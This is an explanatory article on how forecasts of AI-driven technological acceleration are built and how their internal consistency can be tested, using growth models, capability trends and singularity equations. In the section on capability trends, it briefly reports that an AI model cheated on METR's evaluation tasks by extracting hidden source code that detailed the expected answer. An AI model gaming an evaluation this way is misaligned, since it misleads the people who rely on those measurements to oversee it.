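# The internal consistency of models that forecast AI-driven technological acceleration

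## How are forecasts of AI-driven acceleration built?

A forecast of AI-driven technological acceleration is a quantitative estimate of how much and how soon artificial intelligence will speed up research, economic growth or its own development. The forecaster makes assumptions about the work machines can do, the computing power available to them and the productivity of research, and uses a model to turn these into dates, growth rates or wages. Published results contradict each other, ranging from output per person growing at about 2% a year until 2100 to world output becoming infinite before 2050.

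In 2015, much of this debate still relied on unstated models. In *Modeling Progress in AI*, Brundage (2015) objected that few theories of AI progress were detailed enough to test, and cited evidence that model-based predictions about AI had generally done better than intuitive ones. Today's explicit forecasts fall into five broad groups: extrapolations of long-run economic history, economic growth models with automation, models of AI improving AI research, extrapolations of capability trends, and surveys or panels of forecasters.

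### Growth, elasticity and calibration

A growth rate is the percentage by which a quantity rises in a year, and the doubling time is how long the quantity takes to double. At 2% a year, doubling takes 35 years, while at 30% it takes a little over two and a half. Exponential growth keeps the same percentage rate, so its doubling time stays constant. In super-exponential growth the rate keeps rising, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. "Explosive growth" can mean either super-exponential growth or just very fast growth. Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) and Erdil and Besiroglu's *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023) both use it to mean world output growing by more than 30% a year, which could in principle be steady exponential growth.

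An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input, with the other inputs held fixed. If 1% more researchers yield 0.5% more inventions, the elasticity is 0.5. Calibration means choosing a model's parameter values to fit data. The same equation can give slowing or accelerating growth depending on the values chosen.

### Extrapolating long-run history

The simplest forecasts extend a curve fitted to estimates of past world output. In the data that Davidson uses, annual growth first passed 0.03% around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise took more than six thousand years and the next about five hundred, so a naive extension puts 30% growth only decades away. Davidson's colleague David Roodman fitted a power law to data going back to 10,000 BCE. On this curve, growth speeds up as output rises, and output reaches infinity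 by 2047.

A forecast that extrapolates past growth depends on the date at which its data start. Over the last 150 years, output per person in the leading economies has grown at a roughly constant 2% a year, and extending that trend gives growth of about 2% a year until 2100. Davidson gives more weight to recent data for near-term predictions, because the data are better, and more weight to the long series for distant predictions.

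Unlike either curve, growth theory includes a mechanism for acceleration: more ideas raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. This loop broke around 1880, as richer families began to have fewer children. AI could restore it if extra output went into adding artificial workers instead of people.

### Growth models with automation

In an economic growth model, the inputs are typically capital (machines and buildings), labour and the level of technology. A production function, the rule that combines them, gives total output, which in turn determines wages and the labour share, the fraction of national income paid to workers. AI changes the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. According to *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), this elasticity is currently no greater than one for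 capital and labour, so labour, the scarcer input, limits output. If AI raises it far enough above one, machines can drive growth on their own. Growth then accelerates sharply and the labour share falls towards zero under almost any standard assumptions. Some versions divide production into many tasks and let AI take over a rising share of them, and the tasks left to humans can then limit output.

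In one such model, Erdil and Besiroglu assume that there is no technological progress and that investment can buy AI workers as well as ordinary machines. Output then grows by more than 30% a year if an AI worker costs no more than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output that society saves and invests. They estimate this cost at about $15,000, using current hardware prices and an estimate that the human brain performs 10^15 operations a second. At that price, a saving rate of 20%, which is ordinary for a Western country, is enough to produce this growth.

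The result depends heavily on the brain estimate. If the cost were ten times as high, society would have to invest its entire output to reach the same growth rate. After weighing many arguments, Erdil and Besiroglu give about even odds that, by the end of the century, widespread automation will occur and be followed by growth above 30% a year.

### The research equation

That calculation left technology fixed. To explain how technology itself advances, many models use an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

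Ȧ = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology and Ȧ is the amount by which it rises per year. L is research effort, usually the number of researchers, and δ (delta) is a constant that converts effort into progress. The exponent λ (lambda) is the elasticity of progress with respect to effort. It is below one when researchers duplicate each other's work or must wait for one another's results. The exponent β (beta) sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find as technology advances. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

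Ȧ/A = δ L^λ A^(−β)

If β is positive and the number of researchers stays constant, the growth rate falls as A rises, because nothing else on the right-hand side changes. Progress continues but slows. With λ = 1 and β = 3, for example, each doubling of technology cuts the growth rate to an eighth, so the next doubling takes eight times as long.

Steady growth therefore needs a growing research effort. Technology grows λ/β times as fast as research effort, and this ratio is the return to research. Economists call such models semi-endogenous because research produces the technology within the model, but long-run growth still depends on a supply of researchers from outside it. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate of about one third for the economy as a whole, so research effort must grow by about 3% a year to sustain 1% growth in technology. They add that the data determine only the ratio, so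 λ and β could both be low or both be high.

### When AI supplies the research labour

Now let AI do the research. The supply of researchers becomes L = C × A, where C is computing power and A is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research work each unit of computing power can do. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives:

Ȧ/A = δ C^λ A^(λ−β)

Better software still makes the next idea harder to find, but it also adds researchers. If computing power is constant, the net effect depends on whether λ is larger than β. If λ is smaller, growth still slows, though less steeply. In the example with λ = 1 and β = 3, a doubling of A now cuts the growth rate to a quarter instead of an eighth. If the two are equal, growth is exponential. If λ is larger, the growth rate rises without any growth in outside inputs, which is self-sustaining acceleration. With constant exponents, A then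 becomes infinite at a finite date.

The threshold is a return to research of one. Trammell and Korinek derive the same exponent, λ − β, for an economy in which capital in general replaces researchers. At a return of one third, automating research would not sustain exponential growth with a constant population. With a growing population, it would raise the long-run growth rate of technology from one third to one half of the population growth rate, a modest change. They also report estimated returns to research above one for software.

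Models of AI improving AI research add detail to this structure. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) trace a loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. The strength of the loop is the product of the elasticities along it. Acceleration sustains itself if this product plus the direct effect of existing algorithms on the search for new ones exceeds one. With L = C × A, the loop contributes λ and the direct effect is 1 − β, so the condition is again λ > β.

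The elasticities may change, however, because a shortage of human judgement, experimental computing power or data can weaken the loop as it runs. Cunningham and colleagues define A by the computing power needed to train a model to a given level, which on one simple measure fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. In L = C × A, A instead reflects the computing power needed to run AI researchers once trained. Using the same A for both means assuming that the two kinds of efficiency rise together.

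In their tentative calibration, the loop is strengthening but still too weak for self-sustaining acceleration. The calibration predates a November 2026 report by the evaluation group METR. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier.

### Extrapolating capability trends

Another family of forecasts does not model the economy or the research process. The forecaster plots the test results of successive AI models against their release dates, fits a line and extends it to estimate when AI will reach a given level of ability. Two measures of ability are common.

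The time horizon comes from METR, a non-profit organisation. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs AI models on the same tasks and fits a curve relating each model's success rate to the time people took. The 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which the model's success rate is 50%. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026) lists time horizons of 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The confidence interval for the 12-hour figure is 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had.

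That interval carries over into any extrapolation. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time in the original plot as four months. At that pace the horizon grows about 45-fold between February 2026 and December 2027. Twelve hours becomes roughly three months of full-time work, while the ends of the interval give less than six weeks and about a year and a half. Forecasts such as the AI 2027 scenario, whose equations also let progress speed up, go further. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* summarises the influential ones as predicting that by 2027 AI will complete tasks that take people years.

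The trend in AI time horizons is more robust than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for errors in the human completion times changed doubling times by less than 10%, but that a systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a four-month doubling time, a shift of that size moves a forecast date by about five months. A deeper problem is that multiplying the horizon by the same factor may not always represent the same increase in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found the move from 3 to 30 minutes much easier than the move from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

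Newer models are even harder to measure. METR (2026) reported in June that its measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's cheating, which included extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In November METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but that results are weaker on tasks that need judgement. For example, AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful.

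AI agents also perform worse at work than the headline benchmark figures suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of the company's own research tasks of two to four hours, and 35% of those of four to eight hours. A 50% horizon on that work would be a few hours at most, well short of the 12 hours METR estimated for an older model. The two sets of tasks differ, so the gap does not refute METR's measurement, but it weakens the case for using a benchmark trend to predict when AI can do a researcher's job.

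The other common measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* lists scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch AI puts the pace of improvement at 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI's internal version of the index shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a Russian trade-press article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

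A single score doesn't show how models differ across skills. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 is ahead of Astra, 167 to 164. A high score also doesn't guarantee useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

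### Asking forecasters

Surveys and panels collect people's judgements, combine them by a rule such as the mean or median, and report a central estimate with a spread. Each respondent may have a model in mind, but the survey need not record it. In one survey of long-run growth that Davidson describes, the experts' mean forecast was that output per person would grow by 2.1% a year to 2100, and all of them thought it 90% likely that average growth would stay below 5%. The organisers had shown them growth data for 1900–2000 and had not mentioned AI or the longer history of acceleration. The survey is therefore weak evidence of what the same experts would expect if AI could do most human work.

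The choice of milestone matters just as much, because some families of models forecast output and others forecast what AI systems can do. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (November 2026), the blogger thezvi put the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research arriving in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. That forecast could come true years before any change in economic growth, so comparisons between the families have to allow for the difference in milestones.

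| Family | Example | Prediction | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run history | Roodman's power law, in Davidson | World output reaches infinity by 2047 | June 2021 |
| Growth model with automation | Erdil and Besiroglu | About even odds of growth above 30% a year by 2100 | 2023 |
| AI improving AI research | Cunningham and colleagues | No self-sustaining acceleration yet, but possible in the near future | September 2026 |
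| Capability trend | Forecasts summarised by Naam | AI completes tasks that take people years by 2027 | November 2026 |
| Survey | Expert survey, in Davidson | Output per person grows 2.1% a year to 2100 | June 2021 |

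## What makes a forecasting model inconsistent, and how is it tested?

Roodman's curve reaches infinite world output by 2047, while the experts in the survey described by Davidson expected output per person to grow by only 2.1% a year until 2100. At least one of these forecasts is wrong, but that alone does not show a mistake in either model, because each forecast may follow correctly from its own assumptions.

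A model is internally consistent if its assumptions, equations, parameter values, code and stated results can all hold at once. A reader can find a contradiction among them without waiting to see whether the forecast comes true. Two consistent models can still disagree because they start from different premises. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace much of the dispute about AI's effects to premises that technical expertise does not settle, including the right time frame for predictions and the long-run path of technological change.

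A consistent model can also be false. Fisher and Severini cite the historian Henry Adams, who extrapolated from the doubling rate of coal extraction and in 1909 expected technological progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. His forecast was wrong, whether or not his arithmetic was correct.

Simulation specialists similarly distinguish verification from validation, and a model can pass either check and fail the other. Lane (2015), in *Validity is a Matter of Confidence*, reports one common version of the distinction, in which verification checks that a program does what its author requires, while validation checks that the relationships in the model are appropriate and that the model can help with the real problem.

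### A small invented model

Suppose a forecaster assumes that AI does a share f of the work in AI research, that f is 0.10 today and rises by 0.15 a year, and that AI's share of the work takes no time. Human researchers then do only 1 − f of the work for each advance, so research runs 1/(1 − f) times as fast as it would without AI. It runs twice as fast when half the work is automated and ten times as fast when 90% is. The forecaster wants to know when AI will have advanced as far as it would in ten years at today's pace.

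Adding up the speed over time gives 4.66 years. But today's pace is already the pace of a field in which AI does a tenth of the work. The formula puts today's speed at 1/0.9, or 1.11, when by definition it is 1. The speed should be 0.9/(1 − f), and progress P after T years is then

P = −6 ln(1 − T/6)

where ln is the natural logarithm and 6 is the number of years f takes to climb from 0.10 to 1. Ten years' worth of progress now takes 4.87 years.

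The speed of progress becomes infinite at the end of year 6, so the model reaches every target by then, however large. It completes a hundred years' worth of progress about eleven seconds before that.

If AI can never do the last 5% of the work, the speed stops rising at 0.9/0.05, or 18 times today's, and a hundred years' worth takes about 10.3 years. Ten years' worth still takes 4.87 years, because f has only reached 0.83 by then.

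### Kinds of inconsistency

Some models produce values that their own definitions rule out. In year 7, the uncapped model puts AI's share of the work at 115% and the speed of research at minus six times today's. The infinite speed in year 6 is harder to classify, because the forecaster may intend the model only for earlier years.

Counting an effect twice is easier to miss because the output looks reasonable. The uncorrected formula counts AI's present contribution once in today's trend and again in f. This error shortens the forecast time for ten years' worth of progress by about eleven weeks. If f were already 0.5 today, the error would shorten it by seven months.

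A model can also conflict with its own data. *Appropriate Summary Statistics for Evaluating the Historical Fit of System Dynamics Models* (Sterman, 1983) describes Sterman's model of the US economy and its energy supply. For simplicity, the model assumes that a constant 80% of primary energy survives conversion and distribution, but the actual figure fell from 88% in 1950 to 70% in 1977. The model therefore understates energy use in the 1950s and overstates it in the 1970s.

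Sometimes a model's code conflicts with its published description. Suppose the forecaster writes that f rises by 15 percentage points a year, but the code multiplies f by 1.15 each year. Both are natural readings of "15% a year". Ten years' worth of progress then takes 8.8 years under the code and 4.87 years under the description.

Finally, a model may use one word or symbol with two meanings. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the automatability of research from its automation. Research is automatable if AI could do it as well as human researchers at equal cost, but firms may keep employing people because of regulation or slow adoption. If the forecaster took today's 0.10 from a survey of what AI does and the yearly rise of 0.15 from tests of what AI could do, the starting value of f would measure automation but its growth would measure automatability.

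Forecasts stated as probabilities can contradict each other as well, by breaking the laws of probability.

### Key terms with several definitions

"Explosive growth", a main term in the debate, can mean either growth above 30% a year or super-exponential growth, and neither implies the other. Steady growth of 35% a year is explosive only in the first sense, while growth that rises from 2% to 3% a year over a century is explosive only in the second.

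The term "recursive self-improvement" is used even more loosely. According to Cunningham and colleagues, some authors apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would cover almost every technology in human history. Favaro and Clark (2026) reserve it for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. Others require acceleration or a feedback loop, but not full automation.

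Cunningham and colleagues define an "intelligence explosion" strictly, as AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues reply that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find or some input becomes a bottleneck.

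The invented model shows how far these definitions come apart.

| Term | Source | Definition | Does the uncapped invented model meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement | Some authors, according to Cunningham and colleagues | A technology contributes to its own improvement | Yes, already today |
| Recursive self-improvement | Favaro and Clark | A technology has fully automated its own improvement | Only in year 6 |
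| Self-sustaining acceleration | Cunningham and colleagues | AI progress speeds up with no growth in outside inputs | No, because f rises by assumption |
| Intelligence explosion | Cunningham and colleagues | AI capabilities become infinite in finite time | Yes, if capabilities rise without limit as research advances |

The model thus reaches infinity without a feedback loop, because f follows a fixed schedule and better AI does not make it rise faster. An author who calls this recursive self-improvement because AI helps with AI research, and then concludes that the process drives itself, is using two different definitions of the term.

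"Singularity" has even more meanings. Fisher and Severini, citing Sandberg, count nine overlapping conceptions. They describe the original one as the point at which exponential technological progress approaches something like a vertical limit. But an exponential curve has no vertical limit, because it takes a finite value at every date. A forecaster who begins with a constant doubling time and ends with an infinite output must therefore have changed an assumption.

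### Units, extreme values and totals

System dynamics, a method for simulating systems with feedback loops, has long had checklists for catching such errors. Jay Forrester and Peter Senge proposed 17 tests in 1980. Zagonel and Corbet's *Levels of Confidence in System Dynamics Modeling* combines these with a later list by Sterman into a set of 24. It also cites a comparison by Wakeland and Hoarfrost, who found that sensitivity analysis, though popular, gave relatively little benefit for the effort it took, while checks of structure and units did better. Their ratings were partly subjective, but they are a reason to start with the tests that take little effort.

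To test units, the checker writes the unit beside every quantity and confirms that both sides of each equation match. Zagonel and Corbet add that the match must not depend on parameters with no real-world meaning, which a modeller could insert to make the units agree. In the invented model, f is a pure share, and so is 0.15 per year multiplied by a number of years. Restating the model in months should not change the result, because the yearly rise of 0.15 becomes 0.0125 a month and the answer becomes 58.4 months. A programmer who switches to months but leaves 0.15 in place gets six months instead.

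*The Validation of Commercial*, a paper on system dynamics models, treats the test for consistent units as essential. A model that fails it is invalid, even if it passes many other tests, because nobody would know how much to trust its outputs.

The units test misses some errors. When a modeller expresses the efficiency of training AI and the efficiency of running it as multiples of their present levels, neither quantity has a unit, so the test cannot detect if the modeller uses one in place of the other.

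Next, the checker tests each equation with extreme values to see whether the results still make sense. Setting f to zero removes AI from research. The uncorrected formula then gives a speed of 1, which is today's pace, even though the forecaster assumed that AI does a tenth of the work. This result reveals the double counting, and the corrected formula gives 0.9 instead. An f of 1 gives infinite speed and an f above 1 gives negative speed, so the model needs a ceiling on f or a stated date beyond which it does not apply.

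Accounting identities are equations that must hold by definition, and the checker tests them at every date in the forecast. The AI and human shares of the work must add up to one, and neither can be negative. The invented model breaks this rule after year 6. In a growth model, the incomes of workers and capital owners must add up to national income. In a model of AI research, the chips assigned to each use must add up to the total stock. Cunningham and colleagues list separate uses of computing power for training models, running experiments and running AI researchers. A forecaster who assigns the whole stock of chips to each use counts it three times.

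### Changing the start, the target and the scale

A forecast should not depend on when someone runs the model. To test this, the checker runs the model for one year, treats the end of that year as the new "today", measures the pace of progress again and runs the model towards the original target. The corrected model gives a total of 4.87 years with or without the restart. The uncorrected model is inconsistent because the same assumptions give a total of 4.66 years in a single run and 4.14 years with a restart. The totals differ because AI does a quarter of the work by the end of the first year. The newly measured pace already includes this contribution, and the formula adds it a second time.

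Varying the target is another easy test. Raising it from ten years' worth of progress to a hundred adds only 1.1 years to the uncapped forecast, and raising it to a thousand adds almost nothing more. When changing the target barely moves the date, the singularity determines the forecast, and evidence about how far AI still has to go is irrelevant. A large target can also hide other mistakes. With a target of a hundred years' worth of progress, the formulas with and without double counting both give 6.0 years.

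The checker can also express the output on a different scale, which may change the shape of the curve but must not change the date of a fixed event. Suppose that AI's abilities have a ceiling, and that research progress P closes a fraction Q = 1 − e^(−P/6) of the gap between today's abilities and that ceiling. In the uncapped model, Q equals T/6. Research progress goes to infinity, while ability rises in a straight line, by a sixth of today's gap each year, and reaches its ceiling in year 6.

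Cunningham and colleagues similarly point out that, in real systems, algorithmic efficiency can accelerate while capabilities do not, for instance if there is a hard ceiling on what models can do. Anyone who claims that AI progress is accelerating therefore needs to say on what scale. For example, if a time horizon doubles every four months, its growth accelerates when measured in hours but is constant when measured in doublings.

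The choice of measure matters as much as the scale. Brundage gives the example of machine vision, where an algorithm's performance on an ordinary computer and its performance on the world's largest cluster are different measures of the state of the art. He suggests speaking of "states of the art" and specifying the conditions for each. A trend that switches conditions partway through mixes progress in algorithms with spending on hardware.

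### Running the model backwards

Backcasting tests a model by running it backwards and comparing the result with the past. The invented model puts f at zero eight months ago and below zero before that. If the forecaster's own records show AI doing 2% of the work a year ago, the model conflicts with those records. The straight line may still be a fair approximation for the next few years, but it cannot describe how automation has developed so far.

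A model can fit the historical record poorly without being faulty. Sterman ran his energy model from 1950, compared about thirty years of simulated figures with the record, and split the error in each series into three parts: differences in average level, differences in the size of the variation, and point-by-point mismatch. The typical error for private investment was 11.7%. Nearly 90% of the squared error came from point-by-point mismatch, because actual investment swings with the business cycle, which Sterman had deliberately left out. The typical error for the real price of energy was 14%, and 58% of the squared error came from a difference in average level. The model had missed part of a long fall in prices before 1970, an error that needs explaining in a model of long-term trends.

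Sterman calls fit to historical data a necessary test but a weak one, because a modeller can always match a set of data to any precision. He quotes the economist Phelps Brown, who thought it "fatally easy to get a good fit" with many different equations when economic series rise and fall together. A more demanding version of the test sets the model's parameters using only the early part of the data, then compares the model's output with the rest.

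### Swapping the curve

Since several curves may fit the same data, the checker replaces the forecaster's curve with another that fits about as well and measures how much the forecast changes. The invented model assumes a straight line for f. Two other curves also start at 0.10 and initially rise at a rate of 0.15 a year. One is an S-curve, f = 1/(1 + 9e^(−5t/3)), where t is the number of years from today. The other is f = 1 − 0.9e^(−t/6), in which the human share of the work shrinks by a constant percentage each year.

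| How f rises | Years to ten years' worth of progress | Years to a hundred years' worth | Does speed become infinite? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 4.87 | 6.0 | Yes, in year 6 |
| Straight line, stopping at 95% | 4.87 | 10.3 | No |
| S-curve | 2.89 | 4.4 | No |
| Human share shrinks by a constant percentage | 5.88 | 17.2 | No |

The value of f six months ago is 2.5% under the straight line, 4.6% under the S-curve and 2.2% under the shrinking human share. A small survey of researchers could hardly distinguish these values, yet the forecasts for a hundred years' worth of progress range from 4.4 to 17.2 years. The S-curve removes the singularity but still brings both dates forward, so early forecasts don't depend on infinite speed.

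Each of these versions is internally consistent if the forecaster keeps to the years in which f makes sense. The test shows how much of the result comes from the choice of curve and how much from the data. If an equally good curve would move the date by a decade, a forecaster who says the data imply that date is claiming more than the model can support.

### Varying the inputs together

Sensitivity analysis identifies which uncertain inputs drive a model's result, while uncertainty analysis measures how wide the range of results is. In *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues criticise modellers for often confusing the two. Their larger criticism is of the common method of changing one input at a time while holding the others at their central values. This method measures sensitivity validly only if the model is linear, meaning that a given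 change in an input always has the same effect, whatever the values of the other inputs.

They illustrate the problem with a cube in which each point is one combination of three inputs. Changing one input at a time never reaches the corners, and every point it does reach lies within a sphere that fills about half the cube. With ten inputs, the equivalent sphere fills only 0.25% of the space, leaving the rest unexplored. Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields, published between 2012 and 2017, and found that 42% failed to explore the space of inputs properly.

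A global analysis changes the inputs together. One standard measure is the share of the output's variance that would disappear, on average, if the modeller fixed a given input at its true value. For example, the invented model might have two uncertain inputs. Either f rises by 0.15 a year or it rises by 0.30, and either none or 10% of the work is impossible to automate. With the four combinations, the model reaches ten years' worth of progress in 2.9 to 4.9 years, and the rate of automation accounts for over 99% of the variance. It reaches a hundred years' worth in 3 to 15 years, and the share of work that is impossible to automate accounts for 93% of the variance.

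Changing one input at a time is misleading here because the effect of each input depends on the others. If AI can do all the work, doubling the rate of automation cuts the wait for a hundred years' worth of progress from six years to three, but if AI can't do 10% of the work, doubling the rate cuts the wait only from 15 years to 13. A forecaster who started from a rise of 0.15 a year and tested only the forecast for ten years' worth of progress would conclude that the 10% AI can't do has no effect.

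Sensitivity analysis also checks the model itself. Saltelli and colleagues point out that if the output depends strongly on an input that ought not to matter, the analyst may have found either a surprising feature of the system or an error in the concept or the code. According to *The future of sensitivity analysis*, some guidelines now require such an analysis as part of good modelling practice. However, it covers only the inputs that the modeller chooses to vary. If nobody varies the shape of the curve for f, the results omit that source of uncertainty and their spread looks narrower than it should.

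### Writing the code again

Many of these tests miss a program that runs smoothly but doesn't compute what its author described. To catch this error, a second programmer writes the model from the published description, without looking at the original code, and runs both versions on the same inputs. In the example above, one version would give 4.87 years and the other 8.8, and the two programmers would soon find that one had added 0.15 where the other had multiplied by 1.15. The attempt also shows whether the description is too vague to write a program from. Critics of the timelines model behind AI 2027 have done a similar check by comparing its code with its text.

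Small differences may simply come from the time step, the interval at which a program updates its variables. Zagonel and Corbet's list includes a question about whether the results change with it. If the program updates the speed of research once a year, the invented model takes 5.22 years to deliver ten years' worth of progress. With monthly updates it takes 4.90, close to the exact 4.87. The step matters much more near a singularity, because the speed changes so much within one interval. If a step jumps over the singularity at year 6, the program goes from a very high speed to a negative one with no error message.

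### What passing the tests proves

A model that passes all these tests may still be false. The version with a 95% ceiling has matching units, sensible extremes and shares that add up to one, and it gives the same answer when restarted. But if f rises by 0.05 a year, ten years' worth of progress takes 7.7 years, and the forecast of 4.87 is wrong. Only evidence about automation can show how fast f actually rises. O'Reilly's *Summary of Confidence Building Tests* likewise states that no test proves a system dynamics model valid, though a combination of tests can show that it is fit for its purpose.

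A model that fails a test can still be usable. Rescaling the speed repaired the double counting in one step and changed the date by weeks. Other faults matter only outside the range in which people use the model. *The Validation of Commercial* compares this with Newton's theory of gravitation, which is still useful for many purposes although it is inadequate for parts of modern physics. Sterman judged his assumption of fixed energy efficiency acceptable because he wanted to compare policies, and the assumption did not affect their relative merits. He would have needed a better figure to forecast energy use.

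The uncapped invented model has a limited range of this kind. It gives exactly the same results as the capped version until f reaches 95%, after five years and eight months. Adding the cap doesn't change its forecast for ten years' worth of progress, which falls within that period, but does change its forecast for a hundred years' worth.

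## Does a model that predicts infinite growth contradict itself?

The uncapped model in the last section reached infinite speed because its forecaster put automation on a fixed schedule. Most published models that reach infinity do so because of feedback, in which a quantity's percentage growth rate rises as the quantity gets larger. The date at which the output becomes infinite is called a finite-time singularity. Critics often treat a singularity as proof that the model is broken, since no population or economy can be infinite. Whether they are right depends on how close to that date the modeller claims the equation holds.

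### Solving the equation

The simplest equation with a singularity is

Ȧ = kA^r

where A is the growing quantity, k is a positive constant and r sets the strength of the feedback. Writing r as 1 + s and dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

Ȧ/A = kA^s

If s is zero, the growth rate is constant and A grows exponentially. If s is positive, the growth rate rises with A. Let A₀ be today's level and g today's growth rate, so that g = kA₀^s. To find A at a later date, move everything containing A to one side, which gives A^(−1−s) dA = k dt, and add up both sides from today to year t:

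(A₀^(−s) − A^(−s))/s = kt

Multiplying by s·A₀^s and rearranging gives

A = A₀ (1 − s·g·t)^(−1/s)

The bracket shrinks to zero after 1/(s·g) years, and A is then infinite. At a growth rate of 2%, this takes 50 years if s = 1 and 500 years if s = 0.1.

With s = 1 the curve is a hyperbola. The first doubling takes 25 years, the next 12.5 and the next 6.25, so infinitely many doublings fit into 50 years. With s = 0.1 the singularity is 500 years away, and the first doubling takes 33.5 years, compared with 34.7 for plain exponential growth at 2%, which has no singularity. Data covering a single doubling could hardly distinguish these two curves.

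When AI does all the research in Jones's equation, s equals λ − β. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, illustrate this case with s = 0.39 and a doubling time of 4.5 months, which makes A infinite after 16.7 months. They stress that this is not a forecast. The date also depends on how the doubling time is defined. Here, it is the time A would take to double if its initial growth rate stayed constant. Because the growth rate rises, the first doubling takes only 3.9 months. If the first doubling itself takes 4.5 months, A becomes infinite after 19 months.

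The equation does not contradict itself. At every date before the singularity, A is finite and satisfies the equation, and the solution ends at the singularity. Using the formula after that date creates a contradiction, since it then gives negative values, as the invented model did in year 7. The model is also inconsistent if another assumption, such as a fixed supply of land or energy, limits A, unless the modeller applies the equation only below that limit.

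### Dates from long-run history

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population estimates. Li and colleagues recount that the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, and they noted in October 2026 that the population was still finite. When the 1960 paper appeared, Time magazine reported that von Foerster did not really believe in an infinite population. He and his co-authors used the date to argue for population control.

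In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer proposed a mechanism that linked population to technology and produced hyperbolic growth in both. According to the philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Kremer found that the growth rate over the last million years had been roughly proportional to population size, which is the case s = 1. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, notes that the factors in Kremer's model can produce a singularity together even if none could alone. But Kremer was explaining the past, and the singularity is a by-product of that explanation.

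In 2000, the economist Robin Hanson modeled similar history without a singularity. He fitted world output with a sequence of exponential growth modes (hunting, farming and industry), each growing roughly a hundred times as fast as the one before. He took the pattern as weak evidence that a new mode could appear within a century and double world output in days. Growth would then far exceed 30% a year, but each mode has a constant growth rate, so output stays finite at every date.

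*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) returned to a curve with a singularity, at which it reaches infinity. The model includes random shocks, so it gives a range of dates instead of one. In the technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2026), Roodman calls an explosion "all but inevitable" and gives 2047 as the median year. Davidson, in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, reports that the model also gives even odds of growth of at least 30% a year by 2043. The gap of about four years is consistent with the equation, in which growth reaches 30% only 3.3 years before the singularity when s = 1.

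Roodman reports, as evidence of a good fit, that most of the historical observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions. But only about a fifth should fall there if the model has the right amount of randomness. The model's shocks seem to be larger than those in the data, perhaps because the figures for early history are reconstructions and smoother than the real economy was. The range around 2047 may therefore be too wide if the equation holds, and it doesn't account for the possibility that the equation doesn't hold.

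Roodman does not take the infinity literally either. He concludes from it that theory explains accelerating growth more easily than constant growth, and that the world system may be less stable than the last two centuries suggest. In his 2020 post for the funder Open Philanthropy, he also considers an implosion caused by environmental damage or an AI disaster. He thinks a mixture of explosive and implosive forces is more likely than either alone.

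### How the curve and the slowdown change the date

A curve can fit past data closely and still give the wrong date for infinite growth. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) includes a hyperbola fitted to world output from the year 1 to 1973. In billions of 1990 dollars, output in year t is 227,906/(1987 − t), which becomes infinite in 1987. This curve accounts for 99.6% of the variation in the data.

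The paper's preferred curve for output is a quadratic hyperbola, a constant divided by the square of the time left before output becomes infinite. This corresponds to s = ½, so at any given growth rate, infinite output is twice as far away as under a simple hyperbola. The choice of curve affects the predicted date far more than it affects the fit. For world population over the same years, the simple hyperbola fits better, accounting for 99.9% of the variation compared with 99.6% for the quadratic one.

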